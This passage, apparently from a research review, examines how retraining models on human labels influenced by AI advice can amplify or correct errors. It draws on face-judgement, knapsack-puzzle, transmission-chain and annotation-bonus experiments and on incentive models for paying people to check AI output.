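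Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained models on games from a public website, leaving out players above a chosen rating, and had the models play a chess program. At a temperature near zero, the models trained only on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not play better than those players, which Zhang and colleagues link to a lack of diversity in its data. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions, which fits the idea that weak players make serious mistakes at different moments.

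In the proofs, experts either know the right answer or choose at random, which is the most convenient kind of error to assume. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), which calls this route to improvement "skill denoising", likewise requires experts whose errors are independent, and finds that a model can outperform its sources only if they are varied enough. If most experts make the same mistake, the majority answer will be wrong.

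The feedback loop reduces this variety because all the doctors see the same recommendation. When they give it a weight of 0.6, the scatter in the lung estimates falls from 15 points to 6. The labels look more consistent, but each now contains 60% of the model's error, which averaging can't remove.

For diagnoses that are either right or wrong, a majority vote can preserve the first model's mistakes even without carry-over. Suppose that 80% of doctors would recognise pneumonia in a certain type of patient on their own, but the model wrongly suggests bronchitis. If 30% of those doctors switch to the suggestion, 56% of all the doctors still record pneumonia, and a model that learns the most common answer corrects the mistake. If 40% switch, only 48% record pneumonia, so the next model suggests bronchitis again, as does every later one. The mistake persists if more than 37.5% of those doctors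 switch, or more than about 29% if only 70% of doctors would have been right alone. In the lung example, the first model's error fades over several rounds because each model's error is an average, whereas here the error is either corrected at the first retraining or repeated in every round.

### From labels to a network to new users

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, measured how an error passes from people to a model and from the model to other people. Their experiments had 1,401 participants. In the main experiment, people saw a set of twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Each face blended a sad and a happy expression in known proportions, so each set had a correct answer, and exactly half of the sets were more sad.

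Fifty people first judged a hundred sets each. Glickman and Sharot used these 5,000 answers as labels to train a neural network and tested it on 300 new sets. Another fifty people then judged sets on their own for 150 trials. In 300 more trials, they answered, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. In a second chain, people took the network's place. They studied the first group's answers and then judged new sets, and another group received those new judgments as advice.

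| Share of answers that were "more sad" (truth: 50%) | Chain with a network | Chain of people only |
|---|---|---|
| First group, whose answers became the labels | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| The network, or people, trained on those labels | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| New participants before they saw any advice | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| The same participants' own first answers while they received advice | 56.3% | 51.5% |

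The network increased a lean of 3 points to 15. It was also slightly more accurate than the people who labelled its data (66% against 63%). Both changes can come from learning the most common answer, as an invented example shows. Suppose people label 100 sets of faces, half of them sad. On 40 clear sets, they are 90% accurate. On the other 60 they guess, answering "sad" 55% of the time whatever the faces show. Their labels are 53% "sad" and 66% accurate. A model that learns the most common answer for each kind of set gets all 40 clear ones right and calls all 60 unclear ones sad. Its answers are 80% "sad" and 70% accurate. Someone who checked only accuracy would conclude that training had improved on the labels.

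Glickman and Sharot tested whether noisy labels cause the enlargement by training the network on artificial labels. When the labels were correct except for 3% switched to "sad", the network also leaned 3 points towards "sad". When the labels were random but leaned towards "sad" by the same 3 points, the network classified every set as sad, a lean of 50 points. The factor *k* was therefore about 1 for the mostly correct labels, 5 for the participants' labels and 17 for the random labels, so no single value describes a training method. Shared errors should grow most on cases that people find hard.

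The last row of the table measures carry-over, because participants gave these answers before they saw the network's answer to the same set. They called 50.7% of the sets sad in the first block of trials with the network and 61.4% in the last, about three-quarters of the way from their starting point to the network's 65.3%. In the human-only chain, the share did not change significantly.

Participants changed their answer in 33% of the cases in which the network's answer differed from theirs, but in only 11% of the cases in which another person's did. Part of this gap came from what participants believed about the source. They switched in 32% of disagreements when Glickman and Sharot presented the human answers as an AI's, and in 17% when the network's answers were presented as a person's. In both of these groups, participants' own first answers became more biased over time, though less than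 in the group that knew it was using the network.

Glickman and Sharot describe the result as a feedback loop, but they did not train a second network on the new users' answers. A rough calculation gives the labels it would have received. If participants switched equally often in both directions, and the network leaned towards "sad" as much on their sets as on the test sets, the final answers were about

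56.3 + 0.327 × (65.3 − 56.3) ≈ 59% "sad".

The second network's labels would thus have been biased by 9 points, compared with 3 for the first network's. It is hard to predict whether the second network would have amplified that bias again. People who share an adviser probably give more consistent answers, and in the tests with artificial labels, more consistent labels led to less amplification.

The original bias also faded with practice. The first group called 56.7% of the sets sad in their first block and 51.9% afterwards, and the later participants had no bias left by the time they began working with the network. The network had learned an error that its labellers were already losing, and it passed this error to people who no longer had it. A company that trains a model on old records may likewise revive habits that its staff have since dropped. But the experiment gives little evidence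 of how long the new bias lasts, and Glickman and Sharot leave that question open. If it wears off as quickly as the first one did, the linear model with a drift back to old habits fits better.

### Accurate advice, and the search for replications

Carry-over can also improve people's judgement. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people watched moving dots and estimated what percentage moved to the right. They then worked with three simple programs, for 30 trials each. One was always correct, one was about 25 points too high on average, and one added random errors. In each trial, participants made their own estimate and decided how much weight to give the program before they saw its answer, so they could not copy it.

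With the accurate program, the average error of people's own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. With the biased one, their average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points, about 8% of the way to the program's. The program with random errors made no significant difference to either accuracy or bias. New groups of fifty each worked with only one program for five blocks. They changed more, and the change grew over time. Participants said the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured effects were equally large.

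The improvement is less encouraging for the diagnosis company than it looks. An always-correct program shows people the right answer after every trial, so the participants received outcome feedback, which the company cannot give its doctors. The programs also followed fixed rules, and nobody retrained them.

A third experiment used a commercial-scale image generator, Stable Diffusion. When asked for photographs of a financial manager, it produced white men in 85% of cases. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38% afterwards. The choices of a control group that looked at abstract patterns did not change significantly. The task has no definite right answer, so it measures influence rather than error.

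Other researchers have found parts of the same chain. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants classified tissue samples with an AI system that was wrong about one type of sample, then classified more without it. The design follows earlier work by Vicente and Matute, in which people kept making the system's mistake after it was removed. Warning participants that the AI could be wrong reduced this effect. The experiment had only five unaided trials with the type of sample the AI got wrong, straight after the assisted ones, so it also provides evidence only about the first few minutes without the system.

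*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* tested simulated recommendations that either matched or contradicted gender stereotypes. Participants' decisions moved strongly towards whichever bias the recommendations contained, and a second experiment with groups twice as large found the same effect. Participants could see the recommendations when they decided, so the results show that they adopted the bias but cannot establish whether it carries over to decisions made without recommendations.

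*Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* found that faces influenced the competence judgments of GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, more than those of human participants. Competence was the only trait with comparable human data. The researchers did not control what the model had learned from, so the comparison gives no value for *k*. None of these studies repeats Glickman and Sharot's whole sequence from labels to network to new users, so the claim that the whole sequence enlarges errors still rests mainly on their experiment with faces.

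### Can people keep what a good model taught them?

If carry-over is strong and lasting, a good first model should leave people better off even after it is removed. Researchers have tested this with *transmission chains*, in which each participant sees how the previous one solved a task, then solves it as an example for the next. Nobody retrains the machine in these experiments, so they test only the human half of the loop.

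In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022), the improvement disappeared. The 177 participants looked for the most profitable eight-step path through a small network of points. People tend to reject any path that starts with a large loss, even if it pays off later. In half of 1,600 chains, the researchers put an algorithm with the opposite tendency in the second position. They tuned it to score about as well as a person overall and did not tell participants which solutions came from it.

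On networks where the human habit is costly, the participant right after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than the person in the same place in a human-only chain. The next participant's advantage was 13 points, which may be chance, and later participants had none. Participants copied fewer moves from the algorithm than from a person with an equally good score. In the human-only chains they also copied less from solutions with large losses, so they were rejecting that kind of solution whether it came from a person or the algorithm. The chains returned to the human level, much as the basic linear model returns to the doctors' error. In a simulation by Brinkmann and colleagues, the gain lasted only if algorithms kept appearing along the chain.

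A later experiment on a similar task had a different outcome. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, divided 1,155 people into thirty populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, three of the first eight players were machines trained on the task. The best strategy was to accept several small losses early to reach much larger rewards. One of the 600 players in the human-only populations found it.

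In all fifteen populations with machines, at least one person in the next generation learned the strategy, and in nine, people still used it in the last generation. These populations outscored the human-only ones by an average of about 405 points in the generation that learned from the machines and 229 points three generations later. Many players understood what they were doing. Between 30% and 50% per generation described the deliberate losses in writing, although they knew nobody in the next generation would read what they wrote.

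Several differences between the experiments could explain the contrast. In the earlier one, participants attempted up to 80 different puzzles, but for each puzzle they saw only one predecessor's solution and could not choose whose. In the later one, players saw the average scores of five predecessors, chose one to learn from, and watched that player solve four puzzles. In the first generation after the machines, 90% of players chose to learn from a machine, without knowing it was one. The strategy was also a simple rule that worked on nearly every puzzle and earned visibly more.

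Choosing predecessors by score seems to matter most. When Brinkmann and colleagues simulated the later experiment, machines had a lasting effect if learners picked the predecessor with the highest score, but not if they picked one at random. The scores in both experiments came from the ground truth. Doctors in the diagnosis loop have no such scores for their colleagues or the software, so they are closer to the simulated learners who chose at random. If the result carries over from a puzzle to a clinic, doctors would probably lose much of what a good first model taught them, especially where its answers went against their habits.

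## What did the knapsack experiment find?

Sühr and colleagues estimated the curve *F* for the *knapsack problem*, a packing puzzle. A computer can calculate the puzzle's best possible answer, whereas a clinic cannot plot its own curve because nobody there knows the true diagnoses. From the knapsack curve, the researchers infer that retraining would settle at about 92% of the highest possible value, but they measured the curve in a single round and did not run the loop itself.

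### The puzzle

A knapsack holds a limited weight, and the player chooses items so that their total value is as high as possible. Take a knapsack that holds 10 kg and these four items:

| Item | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 kg | £13 |
| B | 5 kg | £10 |
| C | 5 kg | £9 |
| D | 3 kg | £5 |

The best answer is to pack items B and C, which together weigh exactly 10 kg and are worth £19. Someone who packs A first, because it is worth the most both in total and per kilogram, then has room only for D, and those two together are worth £18.

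*Economic performance* is the value packed divided by the highest value possible. Packing A and D scores 18/19, or 95%, and packing B and D scores 15/19, or 79%. Sühr and colleagues also use a stricter measure, *optimality*, which is 1 if the packing reaches the highest possible value and 0 otherwise, so packing A and D scores 0. Optimality is closer to how one would judge a diagnosis, where a near miss is usually still wrong.

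Each puzzle had 18 items, which can be combined in 262,144 ways. Sühr and colleagues generated the puzzles so that heavier items were nearly always more valuable (the correlation averaged 0.98). This makes them hard, because few items offer much more value for their weight than the rest. People can start after a short tutorial, but the best answer isn't obvious. A standard algorithm finds it exactly, so the researchers could imagine a company that sees only people's answers and still know how good those answers were.

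The puzzle is easier than a diagnosis in one respect, because the screen shows the total value of the items packed so far. A player can use that total to tell which of two packings is better without knowing the best one, while a doctor deciding between bronchitis and pneumonia has no score for comparing the two diagnoses.

### Six models and a group without advice

Sühr and colleagues recruited people in the UK through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Of the 1,408 who finished, they excluded 119 who had reloaded the page or used the browser's back button, which left 1,289. About 97% had never heard of the knapsack problem. After a tutorial and two practice puzzles with feedback, each participant solved ten puzzles, with three minutes for each. They learned their scores only at the end, so, like the doctors in the diagnosis loop, they got no outcome feedback while they worked.

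Of the participants, 396 took part only in a comparison of bonus payments and saw no advice. The other 893 all had the same bonus. Sühr and colleagues randomly assigned them to one of six models or to a control group without advice.

The models were neural networks that took the weights, the values and the limit, and scored each item by how likely it was to belong in the best packing. The software then packed items in order of their scores until it reached the limit. Sühr and colleagues chose networks of different quality, with average economic performance between 71.7% and 92.0%. Packing items at random scores about 60%, so the weakest model was not far above chance.

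| Advice from | Model alone | Participants | Economic performance compared with no advice | Share of optimal answers compared with no advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | – | 117 | – | – |
| Model 1 | 71.7% | 64 | −1.3 points | −4.1 points |
| Model 2 | 80.0% | 78 | +0.1 | −1.6 |
| Model 3 | 84.4% | 194 | +0.5 | −3.2 |
| Model 4 | 88.4% | 179 | +1.5 | +3.3 |
| Model 5 | 89.9% | 70 | +2.5 | +5.2 |
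| Model 6 | 92.0% | 191 | +2.1 | +8.8 |

(The last two columns are regression estimates that adjust for the time participants spent on each puzzle.)

### A nearly flat curve

Participants' average economic performance, not adjusted for time, was 90.9% without advice, 89.4% with the weakest model and 92.6% with the strongest. Improving the model by 20 points therefore raised participants' performance by only about 3 points.

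The human gain, the amount by which people improved on the model, fell from 17.5 points with the weakest model to 0.5 with the strongest. The 17.5-point gain mostly reflects how poor the weakest model was, since the control group, which had no advice, beat that model by 19 points. People who used the weakest model did 1.5 points worse than the control group, so any effect it had was probably harmful, though the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.147).

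In the time-adjusted regression, the loss from the weakest model is 1.3 points and statistically significant. This seems to be because the standard error is less than half the size that the unadjusted comparison implies, as if each participant's ten answers had come from ten different people. With the larger standard error, the loss is not significant, but the benefit of the strongest model still is.

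Sühr and colleagues suggest that people may try less hard when they have a recommendation, without giving up altogether. The time people spent on each puzzle doesn't clearly support this, because it shows no pattern across the groups.

Model 6, at the top of the range, was slightly better than unassisted participants, and the people who used it did at least as well as the model. In the earlier experiments with radiologists and recruiters, people given a model better than themselves made worse decisions than the model did. The display may explain the difference, because participants could see what each packing was worth, while recruiters could not tell whether the model's judgement of an applicant or their own was right.

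### From one round to a path

Sühr and colleagues join their six points with straight segments to approximate the curve. A single line through the first and last points is enough to see where it leads:

*F*(*u*) = 89.4 + 0.158 × (*u* − 71.7).

Under perfect learning, a company that starts with the weakest model gets labels of 89.4% quality in the first round. The next model matches that quality and leads to labels of 92.2%, and the one after that leads to 92.6%. The path settles near 92.7%. It is calculated from two measured points, and nobody has observed the later rounds.

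The line is much flatter than the 45-degree line, so the two cross only once, and each round removes about 84% of the remaining distance to that crossing. The choice of first model therefore hardly affects the final result, unlike at the invented hospital with three stable points. Sühr and colleagues conclude that the decision to deploy is simple for this task, because every starting point in the tested range leads to better performance than humans achieve unassisted.

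The long-run benefit is small, however. A company that trained its first model on unassisted answers would start at 90.9% and end at 92.7%, which closes a fifth of the gap between unassisted people and perfect answers.

### Answers worse than the one on screen

The top of the screen showed the value of the recommended packing near the value of the participant's own. Participants still often submitted packings worth less than the recommended one. In the four-item example, this would mean submitting A and D, worth £18, when the recommendation was B and C, worth £19.

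Sühr and colleagues calculated how participants would have performed if each had submitted the better of their own solution and the model's. Performance would have been higher at every level of model quality, with the largest gains for the best models, and the stable point would have been above 92%.

Participants can improve on the model's answers to some puzzles even when their average gain is zero. Suppose the model scores 88% on one puzzle and 96% on another, and a participant submits packings that score 94% and 90%. Both average 92%, so the human gain is zero and the process looks settled. Taking the better packing for each puzzle gives 94% and 96%, an average of 95%. The best model in the experiment left room for this kind of selection, because its scores had a standard deviation of 8.5 points across puzzles.

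After people submit their answers, the company could compare each one with the model's packing and keep the better of the two. The result is never worse than the model's packing, so this rule guarantees the condition for collaborative improvement. With perfect learning, quality would stop rising only once nobody could beat any of the model's packings. The no-free-lunch theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns rules for combining probabilities when nobody can check which party is right. The diagnosis company cannot make that check, so it cannot use the rule.

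Sühr and colleagues found that as the model improved, participants followed its recommendation more often. When they departed from it, their own answers were also more likely to be worse than the recommendation. This second finding doesn't show that people became less sensible, since answers of the same quality would fall short more often against a better recommendation. Some of the poor answers may also have been unfinished, because the software submitted whatever was in the knapsack if a participant didn't press the submit button within three minutes.

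### Does 92% mark an equilibrium?

Sühr and colleagues treat the strongest model as a stable point because the gain over it was small and not statistically different from zero (*p* = 0.46). But an estimate of 0.5 points with that *p*-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.8 to 1.8 points, so the gain may still be real. If the curve keeps the same slope, the stable point could be anywhere between about 91% and 94%. An experiment would need nearly 3,000 people with that one model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of half a point, and this one had 191.

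The path calculated above reaches 92.2% in its second round, and its later rounds depend on a part of the curve that nobody has measured, beyond the strongest model tested. The path would settle near 92% only if the curve stays flat there. If each further point of model quality added half a point to the quality of participants' answers, the path would settle at about 93.2%, and if it added nine-tenths of a point, at about 98%. The curve could well become steeper, because participants followed better models more often. In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters improved sharply only with the near-perfect model. Sühr and colleagues could have tested this with the exact solutions they already had, but they used networks because they wanted recommendations with the uneven quality of real predictions.

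#### The models learned from perfect answers

All six models in the experiment learned from optimal solutions instead of people's answers, so no participant received advice from a model trained on other participants' assisted answers. Sühr and colleagues give cost as the reason, since retraining would have required them to run the study again after each model.

This affects the kinds of errors people had to correct. Suppose most people are tempted to pack item A first. A network trained on optimal solutions need not share that habit, so it and the participants often make errors on different puzzles, and each can help correct the other's. A network trained on people's answers would learn to pack A first, and would then recommend the same mistake to the next participants. The gains in the experiment are therefore probably larger than a real loop would produce.

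The training results also cast doubt on perfect learning. The best network learned from optimal labels and still scored only 92.0%. It also had help, such as a list of items sorted by value per unit of weight, that Sühr and colleagues say a company working with diagnoses could not use. If every later model also achieved 92% of the quality of its labels, the line above would lead to a model at 84.0% and assisted answers at 91.3%, only 0.4 points above the 90.9% people reach without a model. The real loss might be smaller, because Sühr and colleagues wanted a range of models rather than the best one possible.

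Averaging out errors over many people can also go badly wrong in a packing task. Suppose ten people solve the four-item puzzle: four pack A and D, three pack B and C, and three pack B and D. Their average economic performance is 92%. A network of the kind used in the experiment learns how often people choose each item, so it gives D a score of 0.7, B 0.6, A 0.4 and C 0.3. These scores don't record which items people packed together. The software packs D and then B, and nothing else fits. The result is worth £15, or 79%, the same as the worst of the ten answers.

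#### Optimal answers were still becoming more common

The stricter measure counts how many of the same answers were optimal packings. Participants found one about 20% of the time without advice and about 29% of the time with the strongest model, so even near the supposed equilibrium, roughly seven in ten answers were not optimal.

By this measure, people improved on every model in the experiment (*p* < 0.001 for each). The three weakest models almost never found an optimal packing, but their users found one nearly as often as people without advice. The experiment therefore found no stable point in the tested range. Sühr and colleagues expect one above unassisted human performance, but they cannot locate it from their data.

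The two measures can disagree because they respond to different changes. Participants with the strongest model turned some of its near misses into optimal packings, but they must also have lost value on other puzzles, since the average value hardly changed. The next model would therefore have learned from labels that differed from the current model's output but had almost the same average economic performance. As at Hospital C, the average could start to change again in later rounds.

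### How the claim changed, and whether anyone has repeated the study

In the abstract of the first version, from May 2024, Sühr and colleagues presented the 92% equilibrium as a finding. In the third version, from October 2024, they call the study a "proof of concept" and write that approximating the system with their data "suggests" such an equilibrium. The later wording fits the evidence better. But in the third version's conclusion, they still state that any path starting between 72% and 92% will converge to about 92%, which the experiment cannot establish. They acknowledge there that they assume perfect learning and did not test every level of model quality. They consider straight lines between the six points reasonable, at least within the tested range.

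Nobody appears to have published an independent replication by October 2026. *Towards Equilibrium in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), an unreviewed preprint, also presents a knapsack study as validation of a theory of human-AI feedback. The study has the same number of participants, 1,408, so it probably uses the same data and should not count as a second experiment. In their review, Fybish and Susnjak cite the work of Sühr and colleagues for its theoretical result.

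Also, no published experiment appears to have retrained a model on assisted answers for several rounds and compared each round with the ground truth. Brinkmann and colleagues followed people over several generations but did not retrain the machines.

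## Can paying people for accuracy raise the quality of the labels?

Raising the curve *F* also raises the quality at which retraining settles, and the most obvious way to try this is to pay people for accurate decisions. This works only if pay makes people try harder and the extra effort improves their decisions. Sühr and colleagues tested this on the knapsack puzzle, with participants who saw no recommendations.

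### Four levels of bonus

Every participant who averaged at least 70% received £2.00. One group could earn nothing more, while three other groups earned a bonus for each percentage point above 70%.

| Bonus per point | Participants | Bonus for an average of 90% | Performance compared with no bonus (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | – | – |
| £0.02 | 98 | £0.40 | 0.0 points (−1.5 to 1.5) |
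| £0.10 | 100 | £2.00 | +0.1 (−1.4 to 1.6) |
| £0.20 | 96 | £4.00 | −0.9 (−2.4 to 0.7) |

(The last column comes from a regression that adjusts for the time participants spent on each puzzle.)

Without the adjustment, the group with no bonus averaged 89.7%, and the bonus groups averaged between 88.6% (£0.20) and 90% (£0.10). No two groups differed significantly.

To test whether participants had ignored the bonus because they didn't understand it, Sühr and colleagues repeated the £0.10 bonus with 117 new people, who had to pass a quiz on the payment rules. The new group scored 0.9 points higher than the first £0.10 group, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.268). This makes misunderstanding an unlikely explanation, although the new group took part in a later round of the study, which had no quizzed group without a bonus for comparison.

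Adjusting for time could hide a real effect of a bonus, which might work by making people take longer. In the regression, doubling the time spent on a puzzle is associated with a score about 2.2 points higher. If a bonus made people take twice as long and their scores rose by that amount, the regression would attribute the whole gain to time. The unadjusted averages don't have this problem, and they vary just as little with the bonus.

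The bonuses paid very little for additional work, however. Each puzzle counted for a tenth of the average. Someone who spent two minutes on a puzzle instead of one could expect to raise her average by 0.22 points, worth 4.5 pence at the highest bonus. Participants earned £12.17 an hour on average, or 20 pence a minute. Someone who cared only about money would have had little reason to slow down. (This assumes that the additional time causes the better score, which the regression cannot show.)

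The intervals exclude large effects, but the bonuses could still have useful ones. The interval for the £0.10 bonus allows a gain of up to 1.6 points, which would close about a sixth of the gap between 89.7% and perfect answers. If people with recommendations gained as much, the stable point calculated from the knapsack curve would rise from 92.7% to 94.6%. Sühr and colleagues also caution that they paid more than the minimum wage and tested only bonuses that rise linearly with accuracy. A different design, such as a prize for reaching 95%, might have a different effect.

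They conclude that bonuses are unlikely to move the curve, but this also assumes that a bonus helps people with recommendations no more than it helps people without them. It could plausibly help them more, because someone who already packs 90% of the possible value has to search hard for an improvement, while a participant with a recommendation sometimes only had to copy the better packing on the screen. But everyone in the recommendation groups was on the £0.10 bonus, and they still submitted packings worth less than the recommended one.

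### A prize for checking emissions figures

Data annotators often check labels that a model has proposed. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave this task to 2,784 crowd workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for the company's greenhouse-gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, with errors modelled on those of real language models, and had experts' answers to compare them with.

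They randomly varied three things:

- **Payment.** Half of the participants could win £0.75, on top of a fee of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%.
- **Effort.** Some participants had to enter the right figure whenever they called one wrong, while others only had to flag it.
- **First impressions.** The figures in the first three tables were either all correct or all wrong.

The results cover the other seven tables, four of which had wrong figures. Neither the prize nor the first three tables made a meaningful difference to accuracy.

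Beck and colleagues suggest that the prize may have been too small or seemed too hard to win, or that people were already doing their best. The prize was worth 7.5 pence to a participant with an average chance of winning, about 4% of the fee. The errors people missed support the last explanation. They caught 82% of the figures with typos such as swapped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the definitions in the instructions. Recognizing one correct figure required knowing two ways of accounting for electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

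These differences matter for retraining because a model that learned the most common verdict would lose the swapped digits after one round but keep the errors of definition. It would also learn to reject the correct figure that most people rejected. A bonus can get people to look again, but it doesn't teach them the accounting rules they need to catch errors of definition.

Participants who also had to enter the right figure flagged fewer figures than those who only had to flag errors, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, and the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for other characteristics. The requirement therefore made people follow the model more without making the labels less accurate overall.

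Attitudes to AI predicted accuracy better than any demographic characteristic. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical half caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures.

This advantage may not carry over to a better model. The model got four of the seven figures wrong, which favoured scepticism. Rejecting everything without looking would have scored 57%, and accepting everything 43%. Suppose a sceptic catches 80% of errors and rejects 40% of correct figures, while an enthusiast catches 60% and rejects 20%. On the seven tables, the sceptic would be right 71% of the time and the enthusiast 69%. With a model that errs in one case out of ten, the sceptic would be right 62% of the time and the enthusiast 78%. For the same reason, making corrections laborious could improve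 the labels when the model is good, because it discourages needless changes, but it would also leave more of the model's own errors in the labels.

### Experiments in which pay did matter

Earlier research on crowd work had found that money affects the amount of work more reliably than its quality. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reported in 2009, in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, that people who were paid more did more tasks but did not do them better. A 2015 experiment by Ho and colleagues, cited in *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), found that performance pay improved quality only where more effort leads to better work. In the emissions task, more effort may not have helped, at least with the errors that most people missed.

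*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested a bonus on people who rated a model's output with and without AI assistance. Without assistance, raters were right 67.3% of the time without the bonus and 68.9% with it, which is not a significant difference (*p* = 0.302). With assistance, raters were slightly less accurate when offered the bonus, again not significantly, and they relied on wrong assistance as much as they did without the bonus. This resembles the result for the radiologists, whose $120 bonus changed nothing.

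A different pattern appears in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), where participants could decline to answer and some could ask for an AI's advice. Advice made answers less accurate. When money was at stake, participants with access to advice asked for it less often and gave more correct answers, but the stakes made no difference to correctness for those without access. This pattern is the opposite of what Sühr and colleagues assumed when they extended their result to people with recommendations. The advice in the 2026 study was harmful, though, and a bonus that makes people ignore advice would reduce accuracy if the advice were good.

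Holstein and colleagues changed what the bonus rewarded. They start from the same trade-off as Huang and colleagues, in which a worker may follow an AI less accurate than herself because it saves her effort. A worker who is right with probability *P<sub>H</sub>* accepts the answer of an AI that is right with probability *P<sub>AI</sub>* whenever

*P<sub>AI</sub>* ≥ *P<sub>H</sub>* − *λ*/(*γ* + *β*),

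where *λ* is the cost of her effort, *γ* the reward for a right answer and *β* the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose she is right 80% of the time, solving a task costs her a penny's worth of effort, and each right answer pays 6 pence with no penalty for a wrong one. She then follows any AI that is right more than about 63% of the time.

They tested three payment schemes on 180 people, who classified 30 distorted photographs with an AI's help. Each scheme paid at most £1.80.

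| Scheme | Any right answer | Additional pay for solving a task oneself and getting it right |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6p | none |
| Static bonus | 3p | 3p on every photograph |
| Dynamic bonus | 3p | 6p, only where the AI's confidence was low |

The dynamic bonus reduced over-reliance and improved the final decisions, while the static bonus led people to pursue the reward at the expense of good answers. Under the static bonus, the worker in the example earns 0.8 × 6 − 1 = 3.8 pence by solving a task but only 3 by accepting a perfect AI's answer, so she would never accept it. The dynamic bonus gives her a reason to work on the photographs the AI is unsure about and leaves her free to accept its answers to the rest. It requires reliable confidence scores and an employer who knows the right answers.

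The diagnosis company cannot pay for accuracy in this way without the patients' true diagnoses. Paying doctors for agreeing with one another instead could make the labels worse. Doctors who see the same suggestion tend to make the same mistakes, so copying the suggestion would be the easiest way to agree.

### Why checking costs more as the model improves

The experiments so far test whether a particular bonus changes what people do. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton business school, study how large a bonus would have to be if people did respond to money. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their finding that the more reliable an AI system becomes, the more it costs to pay someone to check it. They call this the *human-AI contracting paradox*. Even if a person and a system would do the best work together, a firm may then prefer to delay using the system,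 let it work unchecked, or choose a less reliable one that keeps people attentive.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, generalise the argument. In their model, an AI system proposes an answer that is wrong with probability *p*, and a worker decides how carefully to check it. In the simplest case, her effort *e* is a number between 0 and 1, she catches an error with probability *e*, and the effort costs her *e*²/2. She never spoils a right answer. If she receives a reward *R* for each right answer, her expected payoff is

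*R*(1 − *p* + *pe*) − *e*²/2.

She raises her effort until its marginal cost, *e*, equals its marginal reward, *Rp*. To make her catch half of the errors, the employer therefore needs *R* = 0.5/*p*. The reward must be 5 when the system errs 10% of the time and 50 when it errs 1% of the time, although checking with full effort would cost her only 0.5.

Most of this money pays for answers that were right anyway. At an error rate of 10%, the employer pays 4.75 per task on average and gets one error corrected in every 20 tasks, so each correction costs 95. At 1%, it pays 49.75 per task and gets one error corrected in every 200 tasks, so each correction costs 9,950.

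But a firm with a better model may want less checking. If a wrong label costs the firm *L*, the effort that minimises the combined cost of errors and checking is *pL*, which falls as the model's error rate *p* falls. With a 1% error rate, keeping the effort at one half is worthwhile only if an error costs the firm at least 50. In a feedback loop, an uncaught error does more damage than the harm to one patient, because the next model learns from it.

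Yin and colleagues keep the model fixed, but their simplest case is easy to extend to retraining. Under perfect learning, the next model's error rate is *p*(1 − *e*), the share of all cases in which the current model erred and the worker missed it. Starting from a model that errs 10% of the time, the table compares a fixed reward of 5 with a reward that rises each round so that the worker always catches half of the errors.

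| Round | Wrong labels with a fixed reward of 5 | Wrong labels if she always catches half | Reward needed to catch half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5 |
| 2 | 3.8% | 2.5% | 10 |
| 3 | 3.0% | 1.3% | 20 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 0.3% | 80 |
| 10 | 1.4% | 0.01% | 2,560 |

With the fixed reward, quality keeps improving, but more and more slowly, because each improvement gives the worker less reason to check. A company that stopped retraining once the gains became small would end up with a model that makes errors its workers could have caught. To keep the improvement from slowing, the reward has to double every round.

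### How general is the paradox?

For rewards that increase linearly with accuracy, Yin and colleagues prove that the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*. The result requires that pay cannot be negative. If the error rate were 1% and the employer could fine the worker 50 for each error she missed, she would again choose an effort of 0.5. She would expect to pay 0.25 in fines per task, and a salary of 0.375 would cover the fines and her effort. But a single missed error would cost her the salary for 133 tasks. Few workers would accept such a fine, and most employers could not enforce it.

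They also prove that under any payment rule that depends only on accuracy, including prizes for a high average, the expected payment to a worker who is indifferent to risk must grow at least in proportion to log(1/*p*). This growth is much slower, since log(1/*p*) only doubles when the error rate falls from 10% to 1%.

The proof of the general result requires a single rule that sustains effort at every error rate. An employer who knows the current rate can pay less by using a rule designed for it. Suppose the employer pays 82 for a batch of 100 tasks, but only if every answer is right. At an error rate of 1%, the worker again does best with an effort of 0.5. She gets the whole batch right 61% of the time and earns about 50 per batch on average, or 0.50 per task, a hundredth of the cost of rewarding each answer separately.

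This rule is only a limited solution. A careful worker loses all her pay 39% of the time, and the employer needs the true answers to all 100 tasks. Retraining also weakens the incentive. Once the error rate has fallen to 0.1%, the same offer produces an effort of less than 0.08, and the employer would need batches of 1,000 tasks to restore it to 0.5 at the same cost per task.

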